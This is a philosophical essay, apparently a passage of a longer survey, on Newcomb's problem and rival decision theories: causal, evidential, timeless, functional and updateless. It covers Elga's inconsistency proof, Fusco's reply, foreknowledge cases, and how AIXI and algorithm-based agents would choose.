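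Holding the laws fixed gives the right answer to both bets, but Kment changes the first bet so that this method fails. In the new bet, the left-hand column applies if the laws, *whatever they are*, combine with yesterday's *actual* state to guarantee that the arm stays down. An agent who holds the laws fixed gives this column the same probability for both acts, so she again prefers the certain loss by $9.

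### Elga's three premises

These bets count against particular accounts of supposition. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves a more general result using two decisions. In both, the agent has credence above one half in a deterministic theory *D* and is certain that she has no influence over the laws or the distant past. She can raise her hand or keep it down.

In the first decision, she raises her hand to endorse *D* or keeps it down to deny *D*, and she cares only about being right. In the second, she gets a large prize if a proposition *H* is true and a small extra prize if she keeps her hand down. *H* states that the condition of the world at the start of 1900, together with *D*, implies that she raises her hand. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the condition of the world in 1900 in place of the predictor and keeping her hand down in place of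 two-boxing.

Elga shows that three premises cannot all be true:

- **Bet:** in the first decision, she should endorse *D*.
- **Two-box:** in the second decision, she should keep her hand down.
- **Suppositional:** some theory gets both decisions right by valuing each act at its expected value on the supposition that she performs it.

The last premise covers evidential decision theory, which supposes an act by conditioning on it, as well as theories that use counterfactuals and those that use dependency hypotheses. To prove the inconsistency, Elga writes down the probabilities that such a theory would use:

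| Supposed act | *H* and *D* | *H* but not *D* | *D* but not *H* | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand raised | a | b | 0 | c |
| Hand down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from the definition of *H*, because if *D* is true, the hand goes up exactly when the state of the world in 1900 leads to it. Bet requires *D* to be more probable supposing she endorses it than not-*D* is supposing she denies it. Two-box has to hold for prizes of any size, so raising the hand must not make *H* more probable than keeping it down does.

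```
Bet:         d + f  <  a
Two-box:     a + b  ≤  d,   so   a  ≤  d − b
together:    d + f  <  d − b,   so   b + f  <  0
```

Probabilities cannot be negative, so at least one premise is false.

Suppose the agent's credence in *D* is 0.9. If she keeps the laws fixed, *D* has a probability of 0.9 whichever act she chooses. *H* is then at least 90 percent probable if she raises her hand and at most 10 percent probable if she doesn't, so she raises it for the large prize, and Two-box fails. If she keeps the past fixed, with *H* at 0.5 whichever act she chooses, *D* has a probability of at most 0.5 if she endorses it, and its negation has a probability of at least 0.5 if she denies it, so Bet fails. Elga also proves that no supposition can keep both the past and the laws fixed when the credence in *D* is above one half.

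The proof assumes that prizes can be any size and that the agent is certain there is no influence. An agent with the universal prior lacks that certainty, but near-certainty does little to relieve the conflict. With a large prize of $1,000,000 and a small one of $1,000, Two-box only requires that raising the hand increase the probability of *H* by less than 0.001. Both verdicts are then possible only if endorsing *D* is less than 0.001 more likely to be right than denying it. For someone 90 percent confident in a theory, the difference should be much larger.

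### Which premise to give up

Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds each premise attractive and does not choose between them. Someone who thinks laws merely summarise what happens could reject Bet, on the grounds that the agent's choice has some influence over what the laws are. This raises her credence in dependence but does not change the decision rule. Followers of Dorr can reject Two-box by keeping the laws fixed and letting the past vary. They also keep the form of the rule but replace causal dependence with a kind of counterfactual dependence that extends to the past.

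Kment changes the rule so that an agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with everything her decision doesn't affect. She should therefore reason evidentially on the assumption that those facts determine her act and causally on the assumption that they don't, then take a weighted average. Suppose she gives determination a weight of *r* for both acts, and the predictor is 99 percent accurate on either assumption. One-boxing is better by $979,000 in the evidential part and worse by $1,000 in the causal part, so it is better overall when *r* exceeds about 0.00102. On these assumptions, an agent who gives causal dependence no credence could still one-box because she slightly suspects that her choice is predetermined.

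Joyce questions whether there is a decision to make. If *D* is true, one of the agent's options is impossible, although she doesn't know which. On his view, she can ignore the cases in which *D* is true and base her decision on the others. In the decision about 1900, keeping the hand down is better in all the remaining cases.

### Fusco's reply

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco grants Bet, Two-box and the zeros in Elga's table. She denies that an agent who starts both decisions with the same credences must still have the same credences in both when she acts. Learning the prizes can make the agent more confident that she will choose one act, and therefore more confident that the laws predicted it.

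In her New Jersey example, a very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the predictor expected the agent to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if the predictor expected the agent to take the bus there. An agent who starts out 75 percent confident of staying values Hoboken at $7.50 and Secaucus at $3.75. In Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation, the agent becomes more confident of choosing the higher-rated act, adjusts her opinion about the prediction to match, and rates the acts again, which leads her to end up in Hoboken.

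Suppose instead that the predictor pays $20 into the agent's bank account if he predicts she will go to Hoboken, and that $5 waits in Secaucus regardless. Going to Secaucus is better by $5 whatever the prediction was, so the same agent takes the bus there. Her initial credences are the same in both problems, but her final ones differ. Fusco's own theory is more permissive than Skyrms's. It allows any act that would still look best once the agent was nearly certain of choosing it, so it also allows Secaucus in the first problem.

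According to Fusco, Elga has shown that no agent can make both recommended choices with the same *final* credences. An objection to causal decision theory would have to show this for the same *initial* credences. If the agent faces both of Elga's decisions at once, adding their payoffs produces a third decision. When a correct verdict on *D* is worth $2,000 and keeping the hand down is worth $1,000, neither act dominates, and causal decision theory is not already committed to either act.

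Fusco does not say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, and she thinks her theory does not need an answer. That is plausible in New Jersey, where the payoffs depend only on the prediction, but harder to accept for the bet on the laws. Suppose deliberation has made the agent almost certain that she will raise her hand, and her credence in *D* is still 0.9. Her credence in *H* is then at least about 0.9. If *H* remains that probable on the supposition that her hand stays down, *D* must almost certainly be false on that supposition, and denying *D* looks at least as good as endorsing it.

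The agent has to let the past vary to reach Elga's verdict on this bet, but in the decision about 1900 she has to keep the past fixed and let the laws vary. Elga's proof that she can't keep both the past and the laws fixed applies to both her initial and her final credences. Fusco's updating explains why those credences differ, but not why the agent should use different methods of supposing acts in the two decisions. Elga mentions a theory in which the method changes with the decision, and notes that its defenders would have to specify how it changes.

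### News from the future

Some cases stipulate evidence of influence on the past. If the predictor sees the future choice, the choice causes the prediction, and Lewis's formula recommends one-boxing. What to do is less clear when the agent has news from the future. *Decision and foreknowledge* quotes Lewis's opinion that such cases are "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", but argues that they pose no new threat to a version of causal decision theory.

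Lewis discussed a crystal-ball case in a 1982 letter. A knight can spend everything he has on armour before a battle. In the version Bourne and Caddick Bourne quote, his chance of survival is 0.99 with the armour and 0.5 without it. A reliable crystal ball shows that he will survive, but not whether he buys the armour. Lewis wrote that he had no idea whether buying it was rational and saw excellent reasons both ways.

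Dependency hypotheses help to explain the knight's uncertainty. Suppose that before the news he had a credence of 0.5 that he would survive either way, 0.49 that he would survive only with armour, and 0.01 that he would die either way. If he was sure he would buy the armour, the news rules out only the last hypothesis, and his credence that survival depends on the armour is still about 0.49. If he was sure he wouldn't buy it, the news also rules out the second hypothesis, and the armour is a waste of money. How much the news changes his credence in the second hypothesis therefore depends on what he expected to do, but Lewis's rule is the same in both cases.

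The philosopher Nikk Effingham thinks the knight should save his money. He argues that time travel can create causal dependence. In one of his cases, an agent can pay a small cost to trick an enemy into trying to use a time machine. The machine works perfectly, and only a very improbable virus could stop the enemy. Effingham holds that the journey is either impossible or even more remarkable than the virus, so the virus would strike if the agent played the trick but almost certainly won't if she doesn't. He counts this as causal dependence, or as good as causal dependence for making decisions. He therefore raises the credence in dependence and keeps the causal rule.

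Bourne and Caddick Bourne object that the argument doesn't carry over to Effingham's other cases. In one, a newspaper from the future reports that a person with one thumb will find a valuable statue. Everyone at the dig seems to have two thumbs, and the agent has a pair of hedge clippers. Effingham thinks she should cut off a thumb. But finding the statue depends on the cut only if, were she to lose a thumb, *she* would find the statue rather than some other person with one thumb. Losing a thumb wouldn't help her search. If she also knows that nobody else will have one thumb, the report already implies that she will find the statue, so she doesn't need to cut off a thumb to get it.

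Price's challenge concerns chance. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) defends a modestly subjective view of causation, modelled on Lewis's account of objective chance. Lewis thought that credences should normally match known chances, but that news from the future could override those chances. In an example of Price's that Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss, God offers a bet on a fair coin that pays £100 for correctly betting on heads and £50 for tails. Satan, who can see the future, adds that the coin lands tails about 99 percent of the time when the agent bets. Betting on heads then has an expected value of £1 and betting on tails £49.50, so Price concludes the agent should bet on tails.

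Price then puts the coin into a Newcomb problem. An opaque box will contain £1,000,000 if the coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads, and a transparent box holds £1,000. Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99 percent of one-boxers and heads for 99 percent of two-boxers. Price argues that anyone who used Satan's information in the first case should also use it here and take one box.

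A causal decision theorist can resist this step. In the simple bet, Satan's information makes tails 99 percent probable whichever side she bets on, so Lewis's formula can use that credence for both acts. In the case with boxes, the probability of tails differs between the acts, but the formula uses a single probability for both unless she thinks her choice influences the coin. She can therefore bet on tails in the first case and take both boxes in the second. She might also conclude from Satan's figures that her choice has some influence on the coin, and a credence of just over 0.001 in that influence would be enough for her to one-box.

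Price would say that she has misunderstood what influence is. He keeps the causal rule but changes what dependence means. He proposes that an event depends causally on an act if an expert evidential reasoner, deciding whether to perform the act, would treat the act as changing the event's probability. By this definition, the coin depends on the choice, so the credence in dependence moves from near zero to near one. Lewis's formula then gives £990,000 for one-boxing and £11,000 for two-boxing, the same values as the evidential formula.

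Bourne and Caddick Bourne leave both the credence and the rule unchanged. They think that one-boxers and two-boxers each act rationally by their own standards and look absurd by the other side's, because each misses out on some money. They even allow for a causal two-boxer when the predictor receives an accurate record from the future of how many boxes the agent takes. She might decide to take both, have an accident that leaves her holding only the opaque one, and find the million in it. If such an accident has a probability of 1 percent, Lewis's formula values deciding to take both boxes at £10,990, far less than the £1,000,000 for one-boxing.

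## How evidential and algorithm-based theories explain the match

An evidential decision theorist can one-box even if she gives no credence to her choice affecting the box. She can believe the content is already fixed, as long as she thinks the box very probably contains a million dollars if she takes only that box. A causal decision theorist with the same beliefs takes both boxes.

Algorithm-based decision theorists also one-box without giving any credence to such an influence. They think the predictor examined the procedure the agent uses to choose, and that this procedure explains both the prediction and the choice.

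### Evidence about a fixed box

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) has the predictor observe the agent's state of mind at 7:00 and prepare the box at 7:30, before the agent chooses at 8:00. The state of mind at 7:00 influences both the prediction and the choice. An agent who one-boxes therefore learns something about her state of mind at 7:00, and so about what the predictor did at 7:30. This changes her opinion about the box's content but not the content itself.

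In this explanation, the choice does not influence the box, so the complexity penalty for such an influence does not apply. The explanation does require a hypothesis in which one state of mind produces both the choice and the filling of the box. An agent can fully represent that hypothesis only if its programs predict its actions as well as its percepts.

Evidential and causal decision theory also call for different data. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains that an evidential agent can watch similar agents play and record what they chose and won. A causal agent needs an experiment that assigns actions at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. The prediction would then be unrelated to the assigned action, so two-boxers would win $1,000 more than one-boxers on average.

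### What an agent learns from its own choice

The main objection to the evidential explanation is that an agent who knows her own reasons learns nothing more from acting on them. This objection grew out of a defence of evidential decision theory in cases like the one where a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection.

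| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Suppose 90 percent of chewers and 10 percent of abstainers have the gene. About 81 percent of chewers then die of abscesses, compared with about 20 percent of abstainers. An agent who conditions only on her choice will refuse gum, although chewing lowers her risk whether or not she has the gene.

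The philosopher Ellery Eells answered in 1984 that the chooser would notice a craving for gum before she chose. If the gene affects her choice only through the craving, then the craving is already evidence that she has the gene, and chewing adds no further evidence. She therefore compares 89 percent with 99 percent and chews. This argument is known as the tickle defence.

The same reasoning can make an evidential agent two-box. Suppose the predictor relies on an inclination that the agent can observe in herself, and the box is full for 70 percent of people with that inclination, whatever they choose. One-boxing is then worth $700,000 to her and two-boxing $701,000. Eells extended the argument to agents who cannot observe their inclinations. Such an agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence, and reconsiders until her decision is stable. Yudkowsky reports that Eells concluded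 an evidential agent would take both boxes, but notes that the process may never end.

An evidentialist can reply that this predictor is poor. Among people with the inclination, it correctly predicts 70 percent of the one-boxers but only 30 percent of the two-boxers. If a predictor is correct for 99 percent of both groups, even among people who know their inclinations, the choice is still strong evidence of the prediction after the agent has introspected. By Hoang's formula, the predictor needs to know only slightly more about her choice than she does.

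Some one-boxers support this reply with practice games for play money. The player reaches for one box but switches to the other at the last moment, or talks herself into a choice through absurd reasoning, and the predictor is right every time. No inclination she noticed beforehand could explain that record. In the gum case, a similar test would break the correlation, because someone who chews on Mondays and abstains on Tuesdays has the same genes on both days.

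An evidentialist does not have to choose where to use the tickle defence. She conditions on everything she knows in both the gum problem and Newcomb's problem, and her choice remains informative only in Newcomb's problem. This is a reply to Yudkowsky's objection that nobody has formally justified using the defence for gum but not for Newcomb's problem. However, the evidentialist's decision then depends on how well she knows herself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that if she is certain of what she will do, the probability of a full box given the other action is undefined.

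They also describe a case in which self-knowledge does not help. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal, then sends a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse.

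Once the message arrives, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal. An evidential agent therefore expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. But before any message arrives, an agent that would pay has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse. Paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, and an agent that would pay receives the message whenever there isn't one, which makes the message almost certain.

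### One computation in two places

To separate cases like the gene from cases like the predictor, Yudkowsky starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are both about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor but has not worked out the product. A reliable source tells her it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each answer a probability of one half.

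If the two screens were independent, there would be a 25 percent chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 and the one on Neptune shows 669,168. Nobody who trusted the calculators would bet on that. The observer has inspected both machines completely, so the correlation comes from her not knowing the answer to the arithmetic rather than from a physical fact she overlooked.

Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the abstract computation's output to the causal diagram, with an arrow to each screen. The variable represents the observer's ignorance of that output, and once she learns the product from any calculator, she knows what both screens will show. He does not claim that computations exist outside the physical world.

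Timeless decision theory, his proposal, treats the agent's decision as the output of such a computation. If the predictor ran the same computation, or reasoned correctly about its result, the prediction depends on that output too. The agent then reasons that if the computation output "one box", the predictor would have foreseen this and filled the box. This requires no signal from 8:00 back to 7:30. On this view, the box is full because the computation outputs "one box", much as the screen on Neptune shows 669,186 because that is the product of 678 and 987.

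A timeless agent chews gum because the gene does not run the agent's computation, so supposing a different output leaves the gene unchanged. A causal agent also has a reason to treat the two problems differently if it can make a binding resolution before 7:00. Resolving to one-box by then would cause the predictor to fill the box, but resolving to avoid gum would never remove the gene.

### The decision rule as a common cause

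Functional decision theory (FDT) developed from timeless decision theory. An agent that follows it chooses how it would like every instance of its decision procedure to behave. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* defines the theory with a kind of diagram that has two levels. The lower level contains ordinary variables, such as the decision and the prediction. Each of these has a mechanism above it, a variable that sets how the ordinary one behaves. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. With the mechanism of the payoff left out, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

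```
decision rule  ----->  mechanism of the prediction
      |                              |
      v                              v
  decision                       prediction
      |                              |
      +---------->  payoff  <--------+
```

The agent's decision rule is the common cause of both the prediction and the choice. The three theories differ in which variable the agent supposes to be different and in how it makes that supposition. The figures below are for a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time and a causal agent that assigns even odds to the box being full.

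| Theory | Operation on the graph | P(full), one-boxing | P(full), two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Learn the decision and infer the decision rule from it | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| CDT | Set the decision and cut the arrow from the decision rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| FDT | Set the decision rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the predictor examined this agent's own decision rule, ordinary physical causation is enough to explain the last row. A causal agent that selected a rule instead of an action would also one-box. FDT goes beyond physical causation when the predictor examined a different copy, because changing the rule inside one machine has no physical effect on another.

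Causal and algorithm-based agents choose differently in a prisoner's dilemma between identical deterministic programs. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. A causal agent assigns the same probability *p* to its twin cooperating whichever move it considers. It therefore values cooperation at 2*p* and defection at 2*p* + 1, and defects. An algorithm-based agent supposes that both copies of the program give whichever output it is considering, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

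To reason this way, an agent has to know where its program runs. Soares and Fallenstein ask how it could recognise its own algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code, and how it should reason about an opponent that copies it only 80 percent of the time. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that nobody can yet say, even in principle, what experiment would show how the world depends on an algorithm's output.

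An agent can have reason to one-box without being certain that the prediction is the output of its own algorithm. Let *r* be the probability it assigns to this, and suppose that otherwise the box's content is unrelated to its choice. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000 × *r* − 1,000 dollars more than two-boxing. The threshold is again 0.001, but it now applies to the probability of a shared algorithm. An agent that assigns zero probability to causal dependence and 1 percent to a shared algorithm should one-box, for an expected gain of $9,000 over two-boxing.

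### Who controls the past

Some one-boxers conclude that people can control the past. In one thought experiment, two exact copies of a deterministic program are light-years apart, each facing a whiteboard and receiving identical inputs. Whatever one copy writes, the other writes too, so either copy can ensure that certain words appear on the distant board by writing them on its own. It can decide what will turn out to have been written there without *changing* the distant board from one state to another. By the same reasoning, a one-boxer decides what the predictor will turn out to have done.

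A proponent of the algorithm-based view objected that this credits the wrong thing. A predictor might foresee which boxes a person will take without being able to foresee what she would draw on a whiteboard, because it has examined only the small part of her that decides about boxes. Her memories and her taste in drawing were not in the predictor's calculation, so the shared procedure controlled it, rather than the whole person.

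He compared this to two calculations. One person checks whether 7 divides 1,331 and bets on the answer. Another person later tests whether 1,331 is prime, which includes the same division. It would be odd to say that the later test caused the bet. On this account, an algorithm can influence only what comes after one of its instances. The predictor ran or reasoned about the algorithm before filling the box, so the algorithm can influence the box's content without any influence going backwards in time.

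### An agent without a variable for its own formula

The participant in the online debate who expected AIXI to two-box considered this a defect of AIXI. He thought a good predictor is accurate because AIXI's formula determines both the action and the prediction. AIXI cannot represent this explanation, because its programs receive the action from outside and contain nothing that stands for the formula. It has to choose between programs in which the box's content does not depend on the action and programs in which the action somehow affects the content, and he considered both false.

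His main opponent, who treated AIXI's action input as part of the world's initial state, thought the second kind of program was nearly right. The real universe's initial state did not include the statement "I will one-box", but the opponent called writing the action on a separate input tape a clever shortcut that lets AIXI avoid modeling itself. He held that the resulting description is wrong only up to a constant, like the difference between universal machines.

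The reply is partly convincing when the box is opaque. The action tape carries the output of AIXI's formula, even though programs have no information about where the tape came from. A program that copies the action to both the robot's arm and the simulated prediction has the same two arrows as the algorithm-based diagram, and it returns the same payoffs of $1,000,000 or $1,000.

The constant still matters, because ten bits are enough to make AIXI take both boxes. Learning how the predictor works would not remove those bits. Suppose AIXI reads a reliable account of how the predictor reasons from AIXI's formula. An agent with a variable for its own algorithm could immediately conclude that the prediction varies with its choice. AIXI's programs can reproduce the account, but none of them contains the fact that would connect the formula to the action tape. A program has to assume that connection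 separately, and AIXI can support the assumption only with evidence such as a record of irregular matches.

Suppose the boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) one-boxes when it sees the full box. Against a 99 percent accurate predictor, it wins $990,010 on average if it takes the $1,000 whenever the second box is empty. Causal and evidential agents two-box and average $11,000. AIXI sees the money before it acts, and a chronological program, however long, cannot make what AIXI sees depend on an action it takes later. The action tape can therefore stand in for the algorithm's output only where AIXI has not yet seen the consequences.

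### When one description is shorter than two

If an agent's programs have to account for its own actions, they can save bits by describing its algorithm once and using it twice. Let the algorithm take *n* bits, the instruction to use it again *c* bits, and any corrections for differences in the predictor's version *d* bits. Reusing the description takes fewer bits than writing it twice when *c* + *d* is less than *n*. The numbers below are invented, with *c* set at 20 bits.

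| Agent's algorithm | Corrections for the predictor's version | Two separate descriptions | One description used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | None | 12 bits | 26 bits |
| 500 bits | None | 1,000 bits | 520 bits |
| 500 bits | 100 bits | 1,000 bits | 620 bits |
| 500 bits | 490 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,010 bits |

Reusing the algorithm does not shorten the program if the agent follows a very simple rule, such as "always take one box", or if the predictor's model has little in common with the agent. The rival hypothesis in the table includes a whole algorithm for the predictor. For a single game, it could instead include only the prediction, which takes one bit. The rival would then need 501 bits, 19 fewer than the program that reuses the algorithm. If the agent has seen 50 predictions of its choices, and the choices follow no simpler pattern, listing all 50 predictions brings the rival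 to 550 bits, 30 more than the program that reuses the algorithm.

AIXI cannot make this saving. Its programs receive its actions as input, so they do not need to describe the algorithm that produces them, and there is no description to use again. A program that simulated the algorithm for the predictor's benefit would have to pay for all of it. (For AIXI's own formula even that is impossible, since no program can compute it.)

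### What to hold fixed

Even where the shared description is much shorter, it covers only what actually happens. To choose, the agent also has to consider an action that it may not take. Take three short programs, in which A is the agent's algorithm, "arm" is the action the agent carries out, and "box" is the prediction that determines the content:

```
program 1:   x = run(A);   arm = x;   box = x
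program 2:   x = run(A);   box = x;   arm = box
program 3:   x = run(A);   arm = x;   box = arm
```

If A outputs "one box", all three programs produce the same history, in which the agent one-boxes and finds the million. They are also practically the same length. Suppose the arm takes both boxes instead. If the agent makes this change at "arm", the box stays full in programs 1 and 2 but is empty in program 3. If it makes the change at "x", the box is empty in all three.

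The universal prior gives each program a weight, but it does not determine which line to change when evaluating a choice. A causal decision theorist changes the arm. She rejects program 3 as a description of causes because it fills the box in the wrong order. An algorithm-based theorist changes the output of A. The two could therefore agree on every program's weight and still choose differently.

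Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also has the agent choose its algorithm's output. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that evaluates each output by searching for proofs of statements such as "if A one-boxes, the agent wins $1,000,000". But A does only one thing. If the search can prove that A two-boxes, then "A one-boxes" contradicts the axioms, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The search could then prove that if A one-boxes, the agent wins $1,001,000, or that it wins nothing.

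The difficulty disappears when A is the search procedure itself, provided the axioms are consistent. If the procedure proved that it would not take an action, it would then select that action, contradicting the proof. But it finds the best action only if it can prove what that action leads to, and it can still misjudge simpler algorithms. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that no satisfactory account of such suppositions existed, and they were unsure whether one was possible.

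### The two-boxer's answer

A two-boxer can accept that one algorithm explains both the prediction and the choice. She denies that this gives the agent at 8:00 any control over what the predictor examined at 7:00. The dominance argument still applies whichever choice the algorithm produces, and a friend who could see into the box would advise taking both boxes in either case.

Algorithm-based theorists reply that she is comparing impossible cases, since an agent cannot two-box while its algorithm one-boxes. That is true of a deterministic agent with a perfect predictor, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Such an agent can take only one action, so every alternative it considers is impossible in the same sense. If its algorithm two-boxes, the case in which the algorithm one-boxes is just as impossible as the case in which only the agent's arm one-boxes while the algorithm still two-boxes. Both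 sides therefore have to suppose something false, and they disagree about which false supposition is useful.

The two-boxer also denies that the one-boxers' winnings show them to be rational. If a powerful being paid a million dollars to anyone who believed that the sky is green, the believers would get rich from a false belief. On the two-boxer's view, one-boxers end up with more money because the predictor gave them better options. They usually choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and take the smaller amount, while two-boxers usually choose between nothing and $1,000 and take the larger.

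An algorithm-based theorist can point out that the being in the green-sky story rewards a belief, whatever the person decides to do, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice, whatever reasoning led to it. A decision theory should be able to take that difference into account. The two-boxer can agree but say that the relevant decision comes earlier. Before 7:00 she would gladly bind herself to one-box, but at 7:15 it would be too late.

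Soares and Fallenstein regard this change of mind as a fault in causal decision theory. A causal agent that will face its copy in a prisoner's dilemma will reprogram itself to cooperate if it can do so before the copying, but will refuse to afterwards, even though its preferences and the payoffs are the same. Two-boxers see no fault in this, because after the copying the change would affect only one player instead of both.
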